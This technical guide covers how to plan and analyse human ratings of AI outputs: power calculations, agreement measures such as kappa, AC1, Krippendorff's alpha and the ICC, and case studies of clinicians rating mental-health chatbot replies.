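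Each extra rating of the same item also tends to be less useful than the last. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few people's votes on an item predict the votes of the rest of its panel. In one set of emotion labels, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. When the aim was to cover many items, spreading a fixed budget across them beat concentrating it on a few at all 15 budgets tested, and the advantage was statistically significant at 14. The paper presents this as a finding about its own data, not a general rule.

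### Planning a study

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and many evaluations have too little. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the most common design at a major language-processing conference in 2019 used three workers and 100 items. With the variation typical of most datasets the paper used, this design could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about a fifth of the scale.

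A power calculation must also match the study's question. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) shows that 200 dialogues with five raters each give an 80 percent chance of detecting very slight agreement among raters. Ranking two similar systems could require a far larger study.

The first step is a pilot, in which a dozen raters might each judge both systems' replies to the same 15 messages. Each rater should judge several replies from each system. Judd and colleagues point out that with only one reply from each, the evaluator could not separate a rater's preference for one system from random error.

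The evaluator then estimates the variances with a mixed model, a regression that accounts for the difference between the systems along with the variation between raters and between items. These estimates are rough. With 12 raters, the true variance between raters could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly three times the estimate, so the evaluator should check that the plan would still work if the variance were higher.

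Next, the evaluator fixes the smallest difference that would affect a decision, whatever the pilot found. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculates the number of comparisons needed by dividing 2.63 by the square of the lead over 50 percent, where 2.63 corresponds to 90 percent power at the 5 percent level. If the evaluator would change chatbots only for a win rate of at least 55 percent, this gives 2.63/0.05², or 1,052 comparisons. The paper's example instead uses the lead from a pilot in which one chatbot won 56 percent of 50 comparisons, and gets 2.63/0.06², or about 731. But after only 50 comparisons, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 70 percent. At 70 percent, 66 comparisons would be enough, and at 42 percent the other chatbot would be better. The formula also assumes independent judgements, so the study would need more comparisons if each rater made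 many of them.

For the assistants scored from 1 to 5, suppose a difference of 0.2 points would matter. The same raters judge both assistants' replies to the same messages. Of the item variance, 0.2 comes from messages that suit one assistant better than the other, and the other figures are as before. The variance of the difference is:

2 × (0.2/N + 0.05/R + 1/(N × K))

For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, the standard error must be at most 0.2/2.8, or 0.071, so the variance must be at most 0.0051. With 1,000 messages and one rating per reply, the items and the remainder contribute 0.0024 to the variance, so the evaluator needs about 37 raters. With 200 messages and five ratings per reply, the number of ratings is the same, but the items and the remainder contribute 0.004, so the evaluator needs about 91 raters.

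The evaluator can use a simulation to check this plan under more realistic conditions, such as uneven workloads or raters who drop out. The evaluator generates artificial ratings with the estimated variances and a true difference of 0.2, analyses them as planned, and repeats this 1,000 times. The power is the share of runs in which the analysis detects the difference. The evaluator should also run the simulation with no true difference, and change the analysis if it finds a difference in much more than 5 percent of runs.

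Once the real ratings are in, the evaluator can calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole raters and whole items. If every rater judged every item, the procedure is:

1. Draw R raters at random from the panel, allowing repeats, and N items in the same way.
2. Collect the ratings that these raters gave these items. If the draw includes a rater twice, count all of that person's ratings twice.
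3. Calculate the difference between the systems.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

Resampling individual ratings instead would make the interval too narrow. In the earlier example, where ten raters each made ten identical choices, it would count 100 separate votes. If each group of raters judged its own block of items, the evaluator should keep the blocks intact. Steen and Markert suggest averaging the ratings within each block and treating each average as one observation, which works only if no rater judges more than one block.

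Resampling cannot make up for a panel that is too small. If all five members of a panel happen to be lenient, every resampled panel will be lenient too, and the interval will not show how a harsher panel would have scored the system.

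## Calculating how far raters agree

Before combining ratings into a verdict, the evaluator needs to know how far the raters agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same answer. However, it depends heavily on how often the raters give each answer. Two people who call almost everything good will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the responses.

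Statisticians have therefore devised coefficients that subtract the agreement raters would reach by chance. Many of them have the form:

coefficient = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement, and this choice can change the result greatly.

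### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, suits two raters who sort the same items into categories. Its chance term describes raters who keep their own base rates, the share of items they give each label, but hand out the labels at random. If the raters call shares p₁ and p₂ of the responses good and the rest bad, then:

chance agreement for kappa = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

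AC1, a later alternative by Kilem Gwet, uses the average of the two shares, p:

chance agreement for AC1 = 2p(1 − p)

To calculate AC1's chance agreement for q labels, the evaluator adds up p(1 − p) for every label and divides by q − 1. As one label becomes more common, chance agreement rises for kappa and falls for AC1. According to the article *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, AC1's chance agreement never exceeds 0.5.

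Suppose two raters judge 200 responses and agree on 150 of them, or 75%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Each rater calls good | Both say good | Only A says good | Only B says good | Both say bad | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 145 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

When raters agree on 75 percent of responses and each calls half of them good, chance agreement is 0.5 for both kappa and AC1, so both coefficients are (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.50. If observed agreement stays the same but each rater calls 85 percent good, chance agreement for kappa is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.745)/0.255, or 0.02. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, and the coefficient is (0.75 − 0.255)/0.745, or 0.66.

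An evaluator therefore needs the base rate to interpret raw agreement of 75 percent, but can't use it to decide which coefficient to believe. Kappa is low because each rater called 30 responses bad and only 5 were the same, barely more than the 4.5 expected from random labelling. AC1 is high, but it would also be 0.66 for two people who pressed "good" at random 85 percent of the time.

Kappa could still be misleading, however. Perhaps most of the responses were obviously good, and the raters differed only over a few doubtful ones. They would then have agreed on the obvious cases for a good reason, but kappa would count most of that agreement as luck. The evaluator can't tell from these ratings alone whether the raters were careful, but could find out by adding some plainly bad responses and checking whether both raters notice them.

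It also helps to calculate agreement for each label. When one rater called a response good, the other agreed 85 percent of the time (145 out of 170), but when one called it bad, the other agreed only 17 percent of the time (5 out of 30). Such low agreement on bad responses is a problem for an evaluator who wants to catch them, whatever the coefficients are.

### The same effect in published data

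In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), which describes a search system for engineering documents, three people graded how relevant the results were. Two pairs of raters had almost the same raw agreement, 76.7 and 77.2 percent, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 52 percent for the first pair and 64 percent for the second.

In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a program that answers questions by retrieving passages from a document. Two annotators judged whether each passage was useful, and whether the passages supported each statement in the program's answers. Many passages were useful and many were not, but nearly all the statements were supported.

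| Document | Question | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | Passage useful? | 150 | 96.7% | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| Anatomy textbook | Statement supported? | 131 | 95.4% | 0.604 | 0.948 |
| Policy brief | Passage useful? | 150 | 97.3% | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| Policy brief | Statement supported? | 175 | 95.4% | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| *Alice in Wonderland* | Passage useful? | 150 | 95.3% | 0.892 | 0.918 |
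| *Alice in Wonderland* | Statement supported? | 77 | 96.1% | 0.749 | 0.954 |

Raw agreement was above 95 percent throughout, but kappa was much lower for the question that nearly every item passed. The most extreme result came from a similar question about 30 statements in the reference answers for *Alice in Wonderland*. One annotator judged all 30 to be supported and the other judged 29 to be, which made kappa exactly 0.

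Rehman and colleagues attribute the lower kappas to the small number of unsupported statements, not to frequent disagreement. This is correct, but the lower kappas also reflect a real difference between the annotators. The published figures for the anatomy textbook imply that one annotator marked 5 statements as unsupported and the other marked 11, including the same 5. Their estimates of how often the program makes unsupported claims would therefore be about 4 and 8 percent.

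### More raters, scales and missing ratings

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger panels, but every item needs the same number of ratings. For each item, the evaluator calculates the share of pairs of raters who agree. If four of five raters call a response good, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, which gives 0.6. The average of these shares is the observed agreement. To get chance agreement, the evaluator squares each label's share of all the ratings and adds up the squares.

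These versions of kappa treat all disagreements alike, which makes little sense for scores. A weighted kappa gives partial credit when two scores are close. On a three-step scale, for example, neighbouring scores might get half credit.

Krippendorff's alpha can handle categories, ranks or scores from any number of raters, even if some ratings are missing. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

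alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole dataset, whichever items they belong to. For categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For scores, it is usually the squared difference. An item with only one rating is excluded because there is no other rating of that item to compare it with, and items with more ratings get more weight.

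Suppose two raters score four replies (4, 5), (2, 2), (5, 4) and (1, 2). The squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their average, the observed disagreement, is 0.75. The average squared difference across all pairs of the eight scores is 4.82, so alpha is 1 − 0.75/4.82, or 0.84. If the evaluator wrongly treated the scores as unordered categories, alpha would be 0.09, because the raters gave identical scores to only one reply.

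James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, surveys these measures and the data they suit.

| Measure | Raters | Data | Can ratings be missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Categories | Only items that both judged count |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories, or ordered steps if weighted | No |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more | Categories | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories, ranks or scores | Yes |
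| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Categories (a version called AC2 suits ordered steps) | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Scores | Yes, with a suitable model |

James treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters sort every item into unordered categories. The two statistics are close when the raters have similar base rates, but not when one rater is stricter. If one rater calls 30 of 100 responses good, and the other calls the same 30 and 40 more good, raw agreement is 60 percent, Cohen's kappa is 0.31 and alpha is 0.20. Alpha is lower because it pools the raters' labels, so a difference in strictness counts fully as disagreement.

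### Why the intraclass correlation falls when items are alike

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. Using the variances from the planning formula for ratings, it is:

ICC = v_item / (v_item + v_rater + v_rest)

With the earlier figures of 0.5 for items, 0.2 for raters and 1 for everything else, the ICC is 0.5/1.7, or 0.29. If the same raters judge a more consistent assistant, whose replies are all of similar quality, v_item might fall to 0.1. The ICC would then drop to 0.1/1.3, or 0.08, because the replies differ less. The raters would be just as precise as before, since a single score would still typically miss a reply's true average by about 1.1 points.

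A lower ICC is therefore not good evidence that a new panel is worse than an old one, unless both judged similar items. If assistants improve until most of their replies are good, agreement coefficients may fall even though the raters work as carefully as before. Reporting the variances, or the typical gap in points between two raters' scores, lets readers see the cause.

The ICC also has several versions. The one above measures the reliability of a single rater's score. The reliability of an average over k raters who all judge every item is v_item / (v_item + (v_rater + v_rest)/k), which rises from 0.29 for one rater to 0.81 for ten. If the evaluator needs only the order of the items, and the same raters judge all of them, differences in the raters' overall harshness don't matter and the evaluator can drop v_rater from the formula. If a report gives "the ICC" without naming the version,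 readers can't tell which of these it used.

### Conventional cut-offs and negative values

Researchers often call a kappa above 0.40 moderate or require at least 0.70. The best-known scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary. *BLUEPRINT* describes a Fleiss's kappa of 0.40 as moderate, although Landis and Koch's scale would label it "fair".

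No single cut-off could work for every task. Suppose two raters each label 85 percent of items correctly, make their mistakes independently and at random, and see every label equally often. Their kappa will be about 0.49 if there are two labels and 0.69 if there are ten. A researcher who required 0.60 would reject the two-label study and accept the ten-label one, though the raters are equally accurate. A single scale also cannot serve different coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against reading AC1 on the Landis–Koch scale. In the worked example, that scale would rate the same agreement "substantial" by AC1 and "slight" by kappa.

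How much agreement is needed should depend on how the evaluator will use the ratings. An ICC of 0.29 is far too low for judging a single reply from one rater's score, but it may be adequate for comparing two assistants' average scores over a thousand replies and dozens of raters.

A negative alpha means that two ratings of the same item differ more, on average, than two ratings picked from the whole dataset. If two raters always gave opposite answers, and each said "good" half the time, alpha would be close to −1. If alpha is far below 0, the evaluator should check whether someone read the scale upside down or the software matched the wrong ratings to the items. The raters may also be applying opposite standards. If alpha is only slightly below 0, the raters usually agree about as much as they would by chance, and the difference from 0 is noise.

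Sometimes a lack of agreement is expected. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) asked people to mark their own threshold for a judgement on a slider. The ICC was −0.079 and alpha was 0.063. The paper argues that this is not a concern because people were reporting a personal criterion, not a property of what they saw. But people who moved the slider at random would produce similar figures. The evaluator has to ask the same person again to tell personal standards from random answers.

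### A rater's agreement with themselves

Within-rater consistency is how often a rater gives the same answer when judging the same item again. To measure it, the evaluator repeats some items, preferably after a long gap so that raters don't remember their answers. Comparing this figure with agreement between raters shows why raters disagree. If raters match their own earlier answers 95 percent of the time but one another's only 70 percent, they are probably applying different standards consistently. If both figures are near 70 percent, most of the disagreement is noise.

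In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on five-point scales for form, meaning and an overall judgement. They rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, and their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. The correlation between different annotators' ratings was 0.688 for form, but only 0.445 for meaning and 0.467 for the overall judgement. Annotators' inconsistency with their own earlier ratings therefore seems unlikely to explain all the disagreement about meaning.

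Consistency can also vary between criteria. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts marked errors in AI-generated descriptions of video clips and later judged 30 of the clips again. Among the Italian annotations, kappa between the two passes was 0.66 for wording that sounded English but 0.19 for missing names. These figures are rough because each error came up only a few dozen times, but they suggest that a criterion that sounds factual can still be hard to apply the same way twice.

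One rater's consistency does not show that other raters would agree. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a collection of medieval Latin documents whose grammar was labelled by a single scholar. He was over 99 percent consistent when identical word sequences recurred weeks or months later, but he acknowledges that a second annotator might have applied the scheme differently.

Raters may also change their standards between rounds. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts again after their original scores had shown little agreement. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. This low self-agreement means the evaluator shouldn't mix scores from the two rounds, but it doesn't show that the annotators were careless, because they had apparently moved towards a shared standard.

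A rater's inconsistency on repeated items also limits how well any method can match their answers. Suppose a rater gives the same yes-or-no answer both times on 82 percent of repeated items, and doesn't remember the earlier answers. If the rater is equally inconsistent on every item, they give their usual answer with a probability of 0.9, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A method that always predicted the usual answer would be right 90 percent of the time, and no method could do better.

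The limit on a program's score is lower if the rater's wavering is concentrated in some items. For example, the rater might be fully consistent on 64 percent of items and toss a coin on the other 36 percent. Self-agreement is again 82 percent (64 plus half of 36), but the best program also reaches only 82 percent. The limit is therefore somewhere between 82 and 90 percent, and a program that scores 85 may have little room to improve.

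*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) found the same 82 percent self-agreement among five experts judging an AI assistant's answers. The study repeated only five questions, and most criteria had three possible scores, so its exact ceiling is uncertain.

### Rater equivalence

Differences between raters further lower the highest score a method can reach. If 60 percent of raters call a response good, no method's judgment of that response can match a randomly chosen rater's more than 60 percent of the time. A low score may therefore be the best possible, so the evaluator needs a human score to compare it with.

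Resnick and colleagues propose a measure called rater equivalence. This is the smallest panel whose combined judgement predicts another rater's answers as well as the method does. The evaluator needs several ratings of each item and proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside one randomly chosen rating of each item.
2. Score the method's predictions against these ratings.
3. Draw one of the remaining ratings of each item, turn it into a prediction, and score it against the same set-aside ratings. Do this again with panels of two, three and so on.
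4. Repeat the process with many random splits, average the scores, and find the panel size whose score equals the method's.

The set-aside answers come from individual raters because a majority vote hides how divided people are. Suppose 60 percent of raters would call each response in a set good. A program that always says "good" matches a random rater 60 percent of the time, but it matches the majority of three raters about 65 percent of the time and the majority of a huge panel almost always. Two random raters agree with each other only 52 percent of the time. Scoring the program against a majority but people against one another would therefore make the program look far better than a person. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against individuals when the panel defines the standard, and checking against the truth wherever possible when there is an independent fact.

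They applied the measure to a program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The program was equivalent to 7.63 raters with calibration and 4.24 without it. Calibration adjusts a program's probabilities to match how often raters apply the label. The program's original developers had estimated that it was equivalent to three to five raters, but they scored it against the majority vote of ten people and used a different sample of comments. The estimate of 7.63 is also uncertain because adding a rater improves a panel of that size only slightly.

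A program that judged the credibility of news events was worth 0.48 raters, meaning it did as well as asking one person about 48 percent of the events and using the base rate for the rest. About 80 percent of all ratings were "certainly accurate", and the program's calibrated predictions ranged only from 78 to 83 percent, so it added almost nothing to the base rate, though its predictions might have looked good without that comparison.

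The third case used Reddit votes to predict which of two images people would prefer. Most images had hundreds or thousands of votes, but the votes predicted preferences only as well as 2.39 raters would, so asking three people would have been more informative.

The result depends on how the evaluator turns the panel's answers into a prediction. If one person prefers the left image, a naive rule predicts that everyone will, and the scoring rule penalises such confident mistakes heavily. With the naive rule, the human panels did so badly that the Reddit votes appeared to be worth 11.41 raters. Resnick and colleagues instead use the other items to estimate how often the next rater agrees after a given set of answers. A method will also seem to be worth more people if those people are careless.

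### What to report

An evaluation that relies on agreement between raters should report:

- The coefficient, including its exact version, along with raw agreement and a separate figure for each criterion. Granqvist and colleagues' experts had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.63 for completeness but between 0.12 and 0.27 for three other criteria, an average of about 0.3. Pooling all the criteria gave 0.54, because the pooled figure also gave the experts credit for differences between the criteria.
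- A confidence interval, which the evaluator can calculate by resampling items. In the worked example, kappa was 0.02 with 200 responses, and the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.16.
- Each rater's base rates. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7 percent of items as stigmatising, while the two others marked 30.0 and 24.7 percent. With base rates so far apart, the new annotator could not have agreed with either of them on more than about 63 percent of items.
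- The rater design, meaning how many raters took part, who judged which items, what training they had and whether they discussed their answers before the evaluator measured agreement.
- Missing data, including skipped items and any that the researchers removed. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier study whose pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.10 to 0.51. Its researchers kept only sentences with a majority label, settled some remaining disagreements by consensus, and then reported kappas of 0.35 to 0.67. The higher figures leave out the hardest sentences.

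## Finding out why raters disagree: clinicians judging mental health responses

An agreement coefficient shows how much raters differ, but not why. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I can't see the point any more", and two psychiatrists score its reply 2 and 4 out of 5. One may have misread the reply, or they may have understood the scale differently, pictured different users, or disagreed about what a chatbot should do for someone in distress. Better instructions would resolve some of these disagreements but not others, so the evaluator needs to know the cause before trying to raise agreement.

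### Five causes and their tests

| Cause | Test | Result that suggests this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Repeat some items | Raters often contradict their own earlier answers |
| Unclear criteria | Reword one criterion and have raters judge again | Agreement rises on that criterion but not on the others |
| Missing context | Add facts about the user to half the items | Agreement rises on those items only |
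| Different severity | Compare the raters' average scores on the same items | One rater scores higher or lower by a steady amount, and agreement rises after the evaluator subtracts it |
| Different values | Interview raters about the items that split them | Raters describe the reply in the same way but disagree about what it should have done |

Comparing raters' averages is the easiest test because it needs no new judgements. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored which stage of recognition language models had reached as a user's delusions grew. One rater averaged 2.47 and the others between 2.09 and 2.21. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was about 0.69 between this rater and the others, but 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three. Most of the disagreement therefore came from how one person used the scale, and taking the median of the four scores largely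 removed it.

Missing context can divide experts even when neither is stricter. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) describes a test of language models in psychiatry for which two psychiatrists read the same clinical notes. Most of their disagreements were about whether a note contained enough information. Sometimes one wanted more information and sometimes the other did. To check whether missing context was the cause, an evaluator could add the missing facts and see whether the two then agreed.

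Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure slips in the HealthBench data because no physician had judged the same case twice. Instead, they cite a study of pathologists who read the same breast biopsies twice. On biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading only 53 percent of the time.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, combined ratings with interviews to find out why psychiatrists disagree. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the user's condition was and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered each message. After a 90-minute training session with practice ratings, three psychiatrists scored all 360 replies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing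 which model had written each reply.

The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
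| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, the cutoff for poor reliability in the guideline the researchers chose. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

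The psychiatrists disagreed more about some risks than others. Jafari and colleagues measured this by the average distance between a score and the mean of the three scores. It was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for replies to users with ADHD. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 would give 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 would give 0.67. Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but their figure for replies about hallucinations, 0.602, is slightly higher than either.

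### Values, severity or the wording of the scale

The interviews showed three clinical outlooks. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was satisfied with most replies that could not. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might drive them away. Rater C stressed culture and circumstances, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

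These outlooks explain the scores for boundaries well. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and told the interviewer that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Rater A accepted a reply if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. Both raters had apparently noticed that the reminder was missing, but only C thought it essential.

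However, the scale also contributed to their disagreement. A reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care where needed. A reply that recommends a doctor, avoids diagnosis and never says it comes from an AI fits half of each description. The researchers could instead have asked whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and, separately, whether it recommends professional care. A and C would probably have given the same answers to both questions and disagreed only about how much the first one matters.

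Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have helped, though they acknowledge that further calibration might resolve some of the differences. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the task, that there is no correct answer for discussion to uncover, and that pressing them to agree might produce conformity. The interviews support this for boundaries, but the researchers did not test a reworded scale.

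The negative alpha for boundaries is weaker evidence of conflicting values than it seems. According to the paper, it means that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. But alpha could also be negative because some raters were consistently harsher than others. If three raters gave every reply 4, 4 and 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater ranked any reply above another. The ICC for boundaries is just above zero, so the psychiatrists' scores had a slight tendency to rise and fall together.

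Raters' strictness also varied by factor. Rater C was the strictest of the three on boundaries and empathy, but gave the highest scores on both harm factors. On the scale printed in Jafari and colleagues' paper, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. If C followed it, C considered the replies safer than the other two raters did, while finding them inadequate in other ways. Jafari and colleagues instead take the high scores to mean that C saw more danger in the replies, and they attribute all of C's ratings to a single demanding outlook.

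Missing context probably also contributed to the disagreement. Rater B said a rater has to imagine who is receiving the reply, and two raters may imagine different people. The researchers could have tested this by adding a short patient history to some of the messages. They could not estimate slips because each psychiatrist scored each reply only once.

The interviews took place after the rating, so the psychiatrists may have been looking for principles to justify scores they had given quickly. In a new study, researchers could ask raters to describe their standards first, use those standards to predict which replies the raters would disagree about, and check the predictions against the scores.

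### What three raters can and cannot show

Jafari and colleagues claim that neither averaging nor adding raters can resolve this kind of disagreement. They are right that more psychiatrists would not bring A and C closer together, but a larger panel would give a more stable average. If these three are typical of psychiatrists, the formula for the reliability of an average implies that a panel would need 42 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80 on boundaries, and 10 to reach it on active listening.

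A larger panel could also show how many psychiatrists share C's view of disclaimers, and whether that view is related to their training or the patients they treat. The study had only three raters, each with a different outlook, so it cannot separate the effect of an outlook from other differences between them, such as clinical experience (Rater A had four years and Rater B had 13). It may also have found three outlooks only because it interviewed three people.

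The narrow confidence intervals in the paper do not remove this uncertainty. The interval for the boundaries ICC, 0.051 to 0.123, is almost certainly too narrow to account for the choice of psychiatrists. With only three raters, the true variance between psychiatrists could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. The study does show that three qualified psychiatrists, given the same instructions, can apply very different standards. Jafari and colleagues call this an "existence proof" and say that other panels need to replicate it before anyone draws broader conclusions.

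The results from HealthBench, which had a much larger panel, were different. Borgohain and Mariathas found that general differences in strictness among 186 physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in their yes-or-no judgements. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion the physicians were applying accounted for another 15.8 percent of the variation, but about half of that share was attributed to other sources when the analysis allowed individual physicians to be strict on particular criteria, as C was on boundaries. These results may not apply to psychiatry, because the physicians judged general medical answers and most cases had only two raters.

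No one seems to have directly replicated the psychiatrists' study yet. Other studies from 2026 suggest that agreement about mental health replies depends heavily on what raters are asked to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated three qualities of emotional support. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse", although the last figure has a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The four raters in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* had an alpha of 0.76 for the stage of recognition and 0.49 for "interpretation".

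### The VERA-MH validation

Clinicians agreed much more closely in VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked how consistently clinicians could apply the test's rubric. They had language models play ten imaginary users, with suicide risks from none to immediate, in 90 conversations with three chatbots.

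The panel consisted of two psychologists and four counsellors or therapists. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation independently. They used a 30-item form that covers specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The answers determine a rating on each of five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation and respecting the limits of AI. The possible ratings are "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

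Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases, or 74.7 percent. Two of the three agreed in another 113, and all three differed in one, so pairs of clinicians agreed 83 percent of the time on average.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. The researchers also worked there and held shares in the company, which gives them an interest in a good result. This does not show that anyone rated dishonestly, and the company has published the ratings and conversations for others to check. The more direct problem is that clinicians at the same company may share habits and policies on managing risk, which Bentley and colleagues acknowledge could have inflated agreement. They recommend repeating the study with outside clinicians.

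Clinicians also received general feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.81 over the first batch, 0.78 over the first two and 0.77 over all three. The feedback did not visibly raise agreement, but agreement might have fallen further without it.

When clinicians disagreed, the gap was often large. The most common split, in 27.5 percent of disagreeing pairs, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The rubric makes such splits likely because the most serious fault determines the whole rating. Two clinicians who disagree only about whether a chatbot offered a suitable crisis line can give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

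### Agreement about safety or about the rubric

The VERA-MH study mainly shows that clinicians can apply the company's rubric consistently, not that they would have chosen the same definition of safety themselves. The people who wrote the rubric had already settled the question that divided Raters A and C. For example, the rubric rates a chatbot's failure to mention being an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A clinician with Rater C's views might consider this far too lenient but could still fill in the form correctly.

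It is reasonable to settle such questions in advance if there are good grounds for the choices. Bentley and colleagues drew on clinical guidelines and research, and consulted outside experts and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. But the clinicians' agreement is not further evidence for those choices. To test the choices, an evaluator could ask outside clinicians to judge the replies without the rubric, as with the careers advisers in the job-advice example.

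The study also tested whether language models could replace the clinicians as judges. Four models applied the same rubric, and their alphas against the clinicians' majority rating ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. A majority rating is easier to match than an individual's, so these alphas are not evidence that the models were better than the clinicians. When the researchers added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

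The models gave nearly the same ratings each time they judged a conversation, but they missed between 15 and 23 percent of the cases that most clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm. Model judges, like human raters, can be much less reliable on some criteria than on others. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three model judges with a human consensus on replies to users with psychosis. Kappa averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across individual criteria and models.

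The clinicians and models judged conversations with simulated users, not real patients. These users were meant to vary in how openly they discussed suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of their openness matched the intended level only 36.5 percent of the time. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not reliably represent guarded users, who are the hardest to help.

### OpenAI's clinician review

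OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that an update to GPT-5 improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In the review it describes, psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o.

OpenAI also scored the new model automatically on separate sets of over 1,000 difficult conversations, but compared it with the previous version of GPT-5.

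| Area | Responses in expert review | Fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o, according to experts | Desired responses from previous GPT-5, scored automatically | Desired responses from new GPT-5, scored automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
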